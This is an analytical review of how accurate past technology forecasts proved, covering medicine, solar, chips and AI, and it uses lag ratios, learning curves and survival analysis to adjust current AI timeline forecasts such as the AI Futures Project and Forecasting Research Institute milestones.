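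These scores are high partly because the test was easy. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as real if any developed country had fully tested it, put it on sale or tried it in the field, even if no army had adopted it. In effect, they treated every forecast as a first-instance forecast. However, they also removed the forecasters' conditions and caveats, which could make a score worse. Two statements said a weapon would *not* be available, which is usually a safer prediction. A study of mental health care forecasts that they cite for comparison found 13 of 18 correct, but half of the 18 predicted that something would not happen.

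Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used a much harder test. Between 2001 and 2005, the magazine *MIT Technology Review* picked 40 technologies that it said would soon have a profound effect on the economy. Funk looked up their sales, mostly for 2015. Only four had passed $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Seven were too vague to measure. Eight technologies that the magazine had not picked also passed $10 billion, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion).

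All four successes and all eight omissions depended on better electronics or a faster internet, so the magazine's best forecasts and its worst oversights were both in computing. An accuracy score for the 40 picks leaves out the omissions. The results also depend on Funk's cut-off date. The magazine chose natural language processing in 2001, and the market for it was only $1 billion to $5 billion in 2015, but language models have since made it one of the most important technologies on the list.

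*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is the only one of these studies that examined timing closely. It tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the reason was not clear from the data.

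Kott and Perconti report that Fye's team counted a forecast as successful if the error was no more than 30% of the time allowed, which means a lag ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. By that standard, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, although they had more years of leeway. About ten of the 85 forecasts in the sample (12%) have a lag ratio in that range, even though most looked no more than ten years ahead. The rate is probably lower partly because the sample includes bold popular forecasts.

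The Japanese reviews are by far the largest. According to Yokoo, expert panels assessed the five surveys from 1971 to 1992, which contained about 4,300 topics. Around 70% were at least partly realised. Health, medicine and life science scored high when partial realisation counted, computing scored high on full realisation, and transport and energy scored low. The panels didn't compare forecast years with actual years, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened.

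The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) followed up 1,596 topics from the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001, and again reports that about 70% were at least partly realised. This was a slightly harder test, because the earlier panels had marked 147 of the topics as unrealised. The published summary does not compare fields.

### Why the studies seem to conflict

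| Study | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Experts judged that it had happened | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | Tested, on sale or in trial use, with partial credit | 76% on average |
| Yokoo | At least partly realised | About 70% |
| Fye and colleagues | Happened close to the forecast date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Funk | Sales above $10 billion | 4 of 40 |

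The success rates range from 10% to 76% mainly because the studies addressed different questions. In most of the studies, forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other fields. This can be consistent with the overshoots for chips and supercomputers, because accuracy ratings don't necessarily show the direction of error. Suppose Kahn and Wiener had expected most businesses to use computers by 2000, and most already did by 1985. Albright's panel would have marked the forecast as correct, although it was 15 years too cautious, because the panel's scale had no grade for events that came early. Computing forecasts from 1967 could therefore be both unusually accurate and, as Kay argued, too cautious.

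The direction of error also depends on whether the count includes open forecasts, those whose events had not happened. Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come early as late, but their comparison probably leaves out open forecasts. Without them, the sample here is also nearly balanced, with 15 events on time or early and 12 late. Counting the 45 open forecasts as late raises the late total to 57. Both findings can be right, but the one that includes open forecasts is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a forecast date.

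Most of the disagreement about how medical forecasts turned out comes from whether partial results count. Only one of the ten first-instance forecasts in medicine came true on time, but eight would count as at least partly realised on the Japanese scale. Medicine often produces a result that works for a few patients or one rare form of a disease, and a grader who accepts partial results will mark that as a success. Forecasts of chip speed leave less room for partial credit, because a chip either reaches a given speed or doesn't.

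The same generous grading can make medicine look ahead of schedule. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came more than five years early, nine of them in life science or health. The panels had graded all 13 only "partially realized". One was a therapy based on a full explanation of ageing, which the experts had expected in 2018 and the panels dated to 2009. Another was a direct link between a brain and a computer, expected in 2020. Yokoo suggests that people wrongly assume biology must take a long time. Yokoo may be right about early demonstrations, but the record of finished treatments suggests that they do take a long time.

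Counting partly realised forecasts as successes also obscures how few came true in full. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), 28% of the topics in Japan's first survey were fully realised after about twenty years, but only 10% of those in the fifth. The share that were partly realised rose from 36% to 58%. Some topics had dates up to thirty years ahead, so not all the unrealised ones had failed. The institute attributes the change partly to an increase in topics about adoption, from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth. Graders find these hard to judge and often mark them as partly realised.

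Energy shows how much a field's score can depend on the wording of its forecasts. The Japanese experts were too hopeful about one kind of solar cell. They repeatedly forecast large amorphous silicon cells that would turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, but the panels marked this as unrealised, and the experts later dropped the material from the topic. Meanwhile, the International Energy Agency was too cautious about solar power as a whole, and solar panels made from crystalline silicon spread faster than it expected.

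## Why some fields ran late and others early

Medical forecasts failed largely because tests on living things are slow and a treatment has to pass many of them. Solar panels and batteries beat their forecasts because costs fell as factories made more of them. The AI results are harder to explain, because forecasters had no measured trend to extend, and then a single advance made several forecasts come true within a few years. In every field, some forecasters also had reasons to prefer an exciting date or a safe one.

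### Extending a measured trend

Anyone with a long record of prices can extend it into the future, which may be why component forecasts did so much better than other kinds. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how accurate such forecasts should be. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock:

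y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The shock in year t is n_t, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks, a measure of their typical size. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error of the forecast is

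K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term arises because each future year adds a lasting shock. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimate of μ, whose effect on the forecast grows with each year of extrapolation. A longer record reduces the second term but not the first.

For transistors, Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data, so m is 37. Ten years ahead, the part in brackets is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7. Multiplying its square root by K gives a standard error of 0.86. The drift over ten years is −5, so the central forecast is e^(−5), or 0.67% of the starting cost. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from the forecast divided by 5.3 to the forecast multiplied by 5.3. Aluminium, which improved slowly, has a record of almost the same length.

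| | Transistors | Aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 38 | 40 |
| Drift, μ | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| Size of shocks, K | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Central forecast after ten years, as a share of the starting cost | 0.67% | 82% |
| 95% range | 0.13% to 3.6% | 47% to 143% |
| 95% range if good and bad years come in runs | 0.07% to 6.4% | 39% to 173% |

The transistor forecast could be wrong by a larger factor than the aluminium forecast, but transistors are certain to get cheaper, while aluminium might not. With only six years of transistor data, the 95% range would extend by a factor of 13 either way instead of 5.3.

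Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of costs that were already known, using six years of data for each. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The table's last row includes their correction for this. They left out 13 technologies with no clear record of improvement, including nuclear power, so the results apply only to technologies that were already getting cheaper. They also found that faster-improving technologies have larger random changes in cost, so large forecast errors in either direction are normal in fast-moving fields.

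The cost of DNA sequencing was hard to forecast because the record was short and erratic. Its 13 years of data have a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83. From 2013, the simple formula gives a 1,900-fold fall in cost over nine years, with a 95% range from threefold to about a millionfold. The actual fall was about tenfold, which is within the range but far smaller than the central forecast.

Forecasts that extend past trends can also be too cautious. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) tested forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies. Forecasts based on past data were closer to the actual costs than experts' estimates, but every method underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because government policies and market changes had transformed the energy industry.

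The method also needs regular measurements. Neild and Pearson could have plotted the number of transistors on a chip, but no one had measured each year how close AI was to earning a degree. Some forecasters had a good trend but overrode it, as Kurzweil did in his forecast of when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain.

### Learning by making

Wright's law dates from 1936, when the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a fixed share each time the total number built doubled. If C(x) is the cost of the x-th unit, then

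C(x) = C(1) × x^(−α)

where α measures how fast the cost falls. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 20% per doubling as a typical figure, with α at about 0.32. The 200th unit then costs 80% as much as the 100th. Ten doublings multiply total output by about 1,000 and cut the cost to 0.8^10, or 11%. A new product can double its total output in a year or two, while an old industry may need decades, so new mass-produced goods get cheaper fastest.

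In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated that the cost of solar panels falls 23% with each doubling of cumulative production (α = 0.38). This helps explain why the International Energy Agency's 2010 price forecast for 2020 was too high. The agency's plan envisaged 210 gigawatts of panels by then, but the world had about 740, or 1.8 more doublings. At 23% per doubling, the extra production would have cut the forecast price from $1,800 per kilowatt to about $1,100. The actual price was about $900. The calculation is rough, because the 23% applies to panels and the prices are for whole installations, but it suggests that the agency overestimated the price mostly because it underestimated how much solar would be installed.

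The pattern does not prove that making more panels caused the fall in price, because lower prices also increase sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when military needs determined how much factories made. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Across more than 500 products, production experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the average fall in cost, though the effect of experience varied widely between products.

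Nuclear power is an exception. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* reports that later American plants of a given design cost more than the first. A nuclear plant is a huge construction project, and builders repeat it only a few times. The type of product may therefore be a better guide to its future cost than an expert's guess. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts are poor at estimating future costs directly, but good at judging how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for customers. Forecasts based on those judgements largely matched the actual costs of solar and wind power.

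Most of the medical treatments BT forecast never reached mass production. A company can't learn much from mass production before it has a product to sell, and cells grown from a patient's own tissue must be made separately for each patient.

### How long one attempt takes

McNerney and colleagues explain Wright's law as the result of trial and error. In their model, engineers try random changes to a design and keep those that lower its cost. If the parts are independent, the cost roughly halves each time the number of attempts doubles. If changing one part also affects two others, each doubling cuts the cost by only about 20%, so halving it takes eight times as many attempts. How fast the cost falls per year also depends on how long each attempt takes.

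In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, Malina (2025) compares a programmer with a biologist whose cells won't grow. The programmer can start testing possible causes within minutes, while the biologist may need several rounds of experiments, each taking days and ruling out only one cause. Malina puts a full cycle of experiments in mice at two to four weeks or more. Making a chip takes from 12 weeks to more than six months, according to the electronics trade association ECIA. The table's ten minutes for software is illustrative, and its drug figure is the average time from the first human trial to approval.

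| Work | One cycle | Cycles in ten years, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a change to software | 10 minutes | About 120,000 in working hours |
| Experiment in mice | 2–4 weeks | 130–260 |
| Making a new chip | 12 weeks to 6 months | 20–43 |
| Taking a drug through human trials and review | 10.5 years | Fewer than one |

Chip makers rarely succeed on the first attempt. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 5% of respondents reported that the first manufactured version of their chip worked as intended, down from 14.4% in 2024.

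Cycle length alone can't explain the results, because making a chip takes longer than running a mouse experiment, yet chips have improved far faster than treatments. One reason is that chip designers can test most of a design in simulation before they manufacture it. Another is that a working chip is already a success, while a treatment that cures mice may not work in people. Malina hopes that better computer models will replace some biological experiments in the same way.

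In medicine, most of the delay comes before anyone has a drug to test. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 36 years from the start of the research behind a new drug to its first approval. Clinical trials took a median of only eight years, so a forecaster who knew how long trials take could still be decades too early.

### Five steps at 80%

For a hospital to transplant a 3D-printed liver, researchers must grow enough cells, print them with working blood vessels, keep the organ alive, show that it works in animals and get permission to try it in a person. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of being complete by 2025, provided the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are complete is

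0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

In the World Economic Forum's survey, 76% of respondents expected the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver by 2025. The transplant probably won't happen, even though each step toward it is likely, because all the steps have to succeed. For the transplant to be 76% likely, each step would need about a 95% chance of success.

If the 80% figures ignore how the steps affect each other, the overall chance could be higher than 33%, because a breakthrough that completes one step may help with the next. It still can't exceed 80%. In drug trials, a real chain of steps with measured odds, only about 8% of the drugs that enter the first phase pass every stage.

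A forecaster who imagines a finished engineered liver may judge whether it seems believable without listing the steps needed to make one. That would explain much of the optimism about how soon a technology would first be achieved, but it is hard to confirm because few forecasters recorded the steps they had in mind.

Forecasts that assume a chain of steps can also be too pessimistic if there is another way to reach the goal. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 55%. Kurzweil thought programmers would have to learn from the brain how to write intelligent software, but AI companies largely skipped that step.

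Forecasts that depend on the same missing advance tend to fail together and then come true together, as several AI forecasts did once language models became available. Costs follow a similar pattern in McNerney and colleagues' model. If one part of a design is much harder to improve than the rest, the total cost stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly when someone improves that part.

### From invention to use

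*Futurism's Track Record*, an informal review of old predictions, concludes that futurists are fairly good at judging what will be possible, but often expect it too early and can't tell which products will sell. This is only one reader's impression, though it fits the World Economic Forum's survey, in which twelve of the thirteen adoption forecasts clearly failed.

Replacing old equipment can take decades even if everyone wants the new kind. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and own nearly 300 million vehicles. No driverless cars were for sale in 2015, but they would have had to make up almost a fifth of all sales from that year on to reach a tenth of vehicles by 2025.

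The law can block a product that works, as it may with the AI director in Kazakhstan. Price is another obstacle and one reason only a third of people in low-income countries are online.

A new technology can also increase the use of old equipment and habits. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of railways, which both supporters and opponents expected to replace the horse. But people needed horses to carry more and more goods to the stations, and the number of horses in Britain did not peak until 1905. The article gives a similar reason to doubt that better communications will reduce travel, since the two have grown together for two centuries.

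Mobile phones and solar panels spread faster than even their makers expected. One reason for solar's growth may be the size of the panels. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* points out that small, modular equipment carries less risk and needs less investment than a large power station. A household can buy a few panels and keep its connection to the grid, so it doesn't have to scrap anything. Even so, Quartz reported that the use of renewable energy had lagged behind the fall in its cost because of politics and opposition from established energy companies.

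### What forecasters had to gain

Luu compared well-known futurists with people who had made better predictions. The futurists tended to apply one big idea to every subject, and to promote their next predictions with a few past successes without examining their failures. Luu scored Kaku's earlier forecasts at 3% and those of another futurist, Patrick Dixon, at 10%. The software engineer Steve Yegge, who wrote about an industry he knew well, scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. The comparison supports the idea that detailed knowledge helps, but it is weak evidence because Luu chose the accurate forecasters from memory.

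A forecaster can also exaggerate a real trend, as Kurzweil did when he overstated how fast life expectancy was rising. Luu adds that much of the worldwide gain came from places catching up with the longest-lived populations, whose life expectancy was rising by only about 0.1 years per year. That slower rate was the relevant one for a forecast about the limits of human life.

An S-shaped curve is easy to mistake for endless growth because the two look almost the same at first. Suppose 1% of a product's possible users have adopted it, and that share is doubling every year. If the doubling continued, the share would reach 1,024% after ten years, which is impossible. On the standard S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users doubles each year instead, so the share reaches 50% in under seven years and 91% after ten. In the first three years, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point.

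Kurzweil knew about S-curves, but argued that a new technology would always take over when an old one reached its limit. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law in much the same way, as a series of overlapping S-curves, so his argument was plausible. Transistor counts kept rising because engineers repeatedly found new methods, but clock speeds stalled because nobody found a replacement for Dennard scaling. Forecasters can't tell from a smooth curve whether progress will continue or stall.

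Incentives can also favour caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" for forecasting an 80% fall in cost within ten years, although the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic. By contrast, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too optimistic for decades, at about a third of the actual cost, according to Farmer and Lafond. They list vested interests among the possible causes of bias in expert forecasts.

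### Telling the causes apart

Slow experiments, long chains of steps and the need for approval all predict delays in medicine. Three cases help to separate these factors from biology itself. DNA sequencing is biology, but companies could test a sequencing machine quickly and sell it without having to cure a disease first, and forecasts of sequencing costs were nearly right. A worm simulation needs no regulatory approval or customers, but it is still incomplete because researchers lack the measurements. Driverless cars run on software, but they needed hundreds of millions of miles of testing and arrived late. The time needed to find out whether a technology works therefore seems to matter more than whether it involves biology.

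In AI, progress should be fast once a method works, because test cycles are short and software is easy to copy. Alex Carlin points out in a blog post that people can judge a program's writing immediately, while a biological design needs weeks of laboratory work. Companies could also speed up progress by buying more chips. But a forecaster in 2005 could not have used these facts to predict when someone would find the right method. AI therefore surprised people in both directions, with years of missed dates followed by several successes in quick succession.

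Almost every treatment in the sample had slow tests, many steps and a regulator, so it is impossible to tell how much each added to the delay. For solar panels, the effects of production and time are similarly hard to separate. Their total output grew by about 37% a year in Lafond and colleagues' data, so a 23% fall in price per doubling is the same as a fall of about 11% a year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts of six formulas tested on 62 technologies, but Lafond and colleagues found it only slightly better than extending the trend over time. The two methods give clearly different forecasts only when output speeds up or slows down sharply, as it did during the war.

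Forecasters' bias is just as hard to separate from the effects of the field. Kurzweil was too optimistic about computers, solar power and ageing, which suggests that some of the error came from him rather than from the fields. But he made few forecasts in each field, and no cautious author in the sample covered the same subjects in the same years.

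## What the record implies for AI forecasts made now

Past forecasts suggest adjusting each kind of AI claim differently, though none of the adjustments is precise. Since 2020, forecasters have mostly been too cautious about AI's test scores, especially in mathematics. Forecasts that a technology will do whole jobs, spread through the economy or cure diseases have a much worse record. Prominent dates for AI that outperforms human professionals run from 2027 to 2050, and correcting them for past errors widens that range.

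### Whether old futurists matter

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky answered a common objection to his view that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics said such claims deserved little trust because past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, worked with Arb Research on its study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their fiction, not for accurate forecasts. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

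| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, out of all | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor. Arb's own summary in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) was that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

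Luu replied that Karnofsky's percentages were too high because they leave out near misses, which Luu counts as misses. Arb also marked as correct some passages that make no prediction, including a series of questions about computers in professional sport. Luu accepted that even on a stricter count, the three writers did better than the futurists in Luu's own review.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagreed about method. Karnofsky argued that current AI forecasts deserve more trust than the writers' casual remarks, because forecasters now survey hundreds of researchers, spend thousands of hours on reports and practise assigning probabilities. Luu answered that a probability adds nothing if it is based on a guess. In one model that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of AI that transforms the world by 2100 ranged from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing became. Luu thought that the estimate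 of future computing costs had not come from a hardware specialist.

Luu's criticism of the model is sound, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is too early or too late. Karnofsky's summary of the model gave about a 50% chance by 2055, and that date now looks more likely to be too late than too early.

A commenter on a forum thread about Luu's essay argued that the records of old forecasts should barely change anyone's opinion of a careful modern analysis, since a reader can judge the analysis directly. That seems right about overall hit rates. Arb's study is especially weak evidence about timing, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb filled in an average. The differences in hit rate between kinds of claim are more useful, as are the AI forecasts of the past few years.

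### AI forecasts made since 2020

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with top records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants gave probabilities for AI's scores on several tests by June 2025. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) concluded that they had underestimated progress, especially the superforecasters. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved.

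| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Progress was faster than most forecasts predicted on all four, although an event with a 20% chance is no great surprise. The experts' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI reached the standard in 2025, so the lag ratios are about 0.4 and 0.2.

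The largest undershoot is also in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, and its proof in November 2026 gives a lag ratio of about 0.07. A mathematician guided the AI, so a strict reader might object to counting this proof. But *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists other problems that people solved in 2026 with substantial help from AI, including the Navier–Stokes problems, which concern the equations of fluid flow.

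Todd also scored his own forecasts. In 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had some reason to want to find that others were too cautious, but he also published his misses.

AI progress in software engineering was slower than forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI had sped up research programming less than the scenario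 assumed. They estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that estimate to 75% in July 2026.

The record on adoption is mixed. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its market value grew more slowly than in the scenario. Forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters who expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now were also right, so companies can buy a great deal of AI before it changes how much an economy produces.

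Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, and that events they promised within six months took six to eighteen months, which implies lag ratios of 1 to 3. In the tournament the experts did better than the superforecasters, which supports Luu's view that knowledge of the subject helps. Effort alone was not enough, since members of the institute's later panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and most of them still underestimated progress on the hardest tests.

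### Two current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the authors think this will probably happen in 2027.
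- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The authors give a 35–65% chance that it will arrive before 2028.

The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. As recently as August, its most optimistic author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only even odds of reaching the first milestone before 2029.

Their main new evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic removed most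 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

The second forecast is much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median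 date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The experts' figures also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, again assuming that it happens this century. Multiplying by 0.8, the chance that it does, gives unconditional chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This moves the date with even odds from 2050 to about 2057.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

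Differences in definition explain why an AI researcher would come before an AI for every profession, but not the gap between the institute's milestone and the AI Futures Project's second one. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat most professionals, so the milestone forecast to come earlier requires more ability. The institute's question adds tests of price, availability and agreement among the panel. Even if those took five years to meet, the forecasts would still differ by well over a decade.

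Wording can still affect the answers in ways that logic doesn't justify. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers put even odds on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but on the full automation of every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that people imagine something different when they hear "occupation". The institute asked about occupations, which may have pushed its dates later. Analysts also have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

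The surveys' timing also explains part of the gap, because the panel answered before METR's study and before most of the year's results in mathematics. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Moving in both directions is a better sign than Kurzweil's steady postponement of longevity escape velocity, but such large moves show that the evidence only weakly constrains any date.

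### Four kinds of AI claim

A forecast about AI can concern a test score, a whole job, widespread use or a result in another science, and each kind most closely resembles a different kind of forecast from 2005 to 2015.

| Claim | Current example | Closest past record | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ability | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030 | Component forecasts: 9 of 19 on time | Small, and lately too cautious |
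| Whole job | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | First-instance forecasts: 2 of 36 on time | Too early, by an uncertain amount |
| Adoption | AI assists with 12% of work tasks by 2027 | Adoption forecasts: 4 of 30 on time | Too early, unless use is already growing fast |
| Biology | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | Medicine, brain and ageing: 20 of 22 too optimistic | Much too early |

The forecast for eight-hour tasks is the panel experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was 2028. Both may already be too cautious, because the experts in the same survey expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

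Test results are a weaker guide to whether AI can do a whole job, because rare failures can matter most, as they did for driverless cars. Automating AI research is an easier problem than automating driving, since a failed experiment injures nobody and the next can start at once. But research also requires choosing worthwhile questions and noticing when a result is wrong, and no standard test measures either skill well.

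### One adjustment worked through

The sample contains ten first-instance forecasts about AI, robots and vehicles whose outcomes are not in dispute. Seven have come true and three are still open. Their lag ratios can be used to adjust the AI Futures Project's forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, if the middle of its 35–65% range is treated as a forecast for the end of 2027.

The median ratio would be 1.8 if the three open forecasts were left out. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes them. Each open forecast counts as waiting up to its known minimum ratio and then leaves the group. When one of the n forecasts still in the group comes true, the estimated share still waiting falls by 1/n of its current value.

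| Lag ratio | Forecast | Waiting just before | Share not yet true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Portable translator; Urmson's driverless car | 10 | 80% |
| 1.6 | Brin's driverless car | 8 | 70% |
| 1.8 | AI reaches degree standard | 7 | 60% |
| At least 1.9 and 2.1 | Nissan's cars; household robots | Leave the group | 60% |
| 2.3 | AI reaches A-level standard | 4 | 45% |
| 3.6 | AI reaches GCSE standard | 3 | 30% |
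| At least 5.5 | Musk's complete autonomy | Leaves the group | 30% |
| 6.7 | Convincing chatbots | 1 | 0% |

The median is 2.3, where the share falls below half, and the quartiles are 1.6 and 6.7. The end of 2027 is 1.14 years after November 2026. Multiplying that by 2.3 gives 2.6 years, which moves the date to mid-2029.

But a ratio barely changes a forecast that is only a year away. Applying the same method to the delay in years gives a median of 10 years and quartiles of 3 and 13, which moves the date to about the end of 2037. The next table compares these adjustments with two based on recent AI forecasts. For the institute's panel, the table starts from 2026 and keeps the assumption that the event happens.

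| Record used | AI Futures Project | Panel experts |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | End of 2027 | 2050 |
| Old lag ratios, 1.6 to 6.7 | Autumn 2028 to mid-2034 | 2064 to 2187 |
| Old delays, 3 to 13 years | End of 2030 to end of 2040 | 2053 to 2063 |
| *AI 2027*'s pace, 65% to 75% | Mid-2028 | Does not apply |
| Mathematics forecasts since 2022, ratios of 0.07 to 0.4 | December 2026 to spring 2027 | 2028 to 2036 |

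The corrected date depends far more on which past record is used than on the arithmetic. Success in mathematics is a poor guide to work with no clear answers, which is a reason to give the last row less weight when the forecast is about virtually all tasks. The other three rows give dates from 2028 to 2040 for the AI Futures Project's milestone. It isn't clear whether the panel's date should move later or earlier.

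The ten forecasts are also not independent, since four came true because of language models and four of the others concern driverless cars. Without the language-model successes, only three of the remaining six have come true, so the data would set no upper limit on the delay. The old ratios are also too high, because the sample excludes forecasts due after 2026 that have already come true. The table therefore shows how little can be concluded from the record and is not a new forecast.

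### AI that speeds up AI research

A stronger objection is that past delays came from researchers working at human speed. If AI now does part of the research, the old lag ratios could be much too high.

METR's figures allow a rough correction. Suppose the panel's experts assumed the old pace when they put the milestone 24 years away. At 1.9 times that pace, the same progress takes under 13 years, which moves the date to about 2039. At 1.4 times, it takes about 17 years, which moves the date to 2043. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, which gives dates from 2048 to 2034. If the experts had already allowed for some acceleration, this correction counts it twice.

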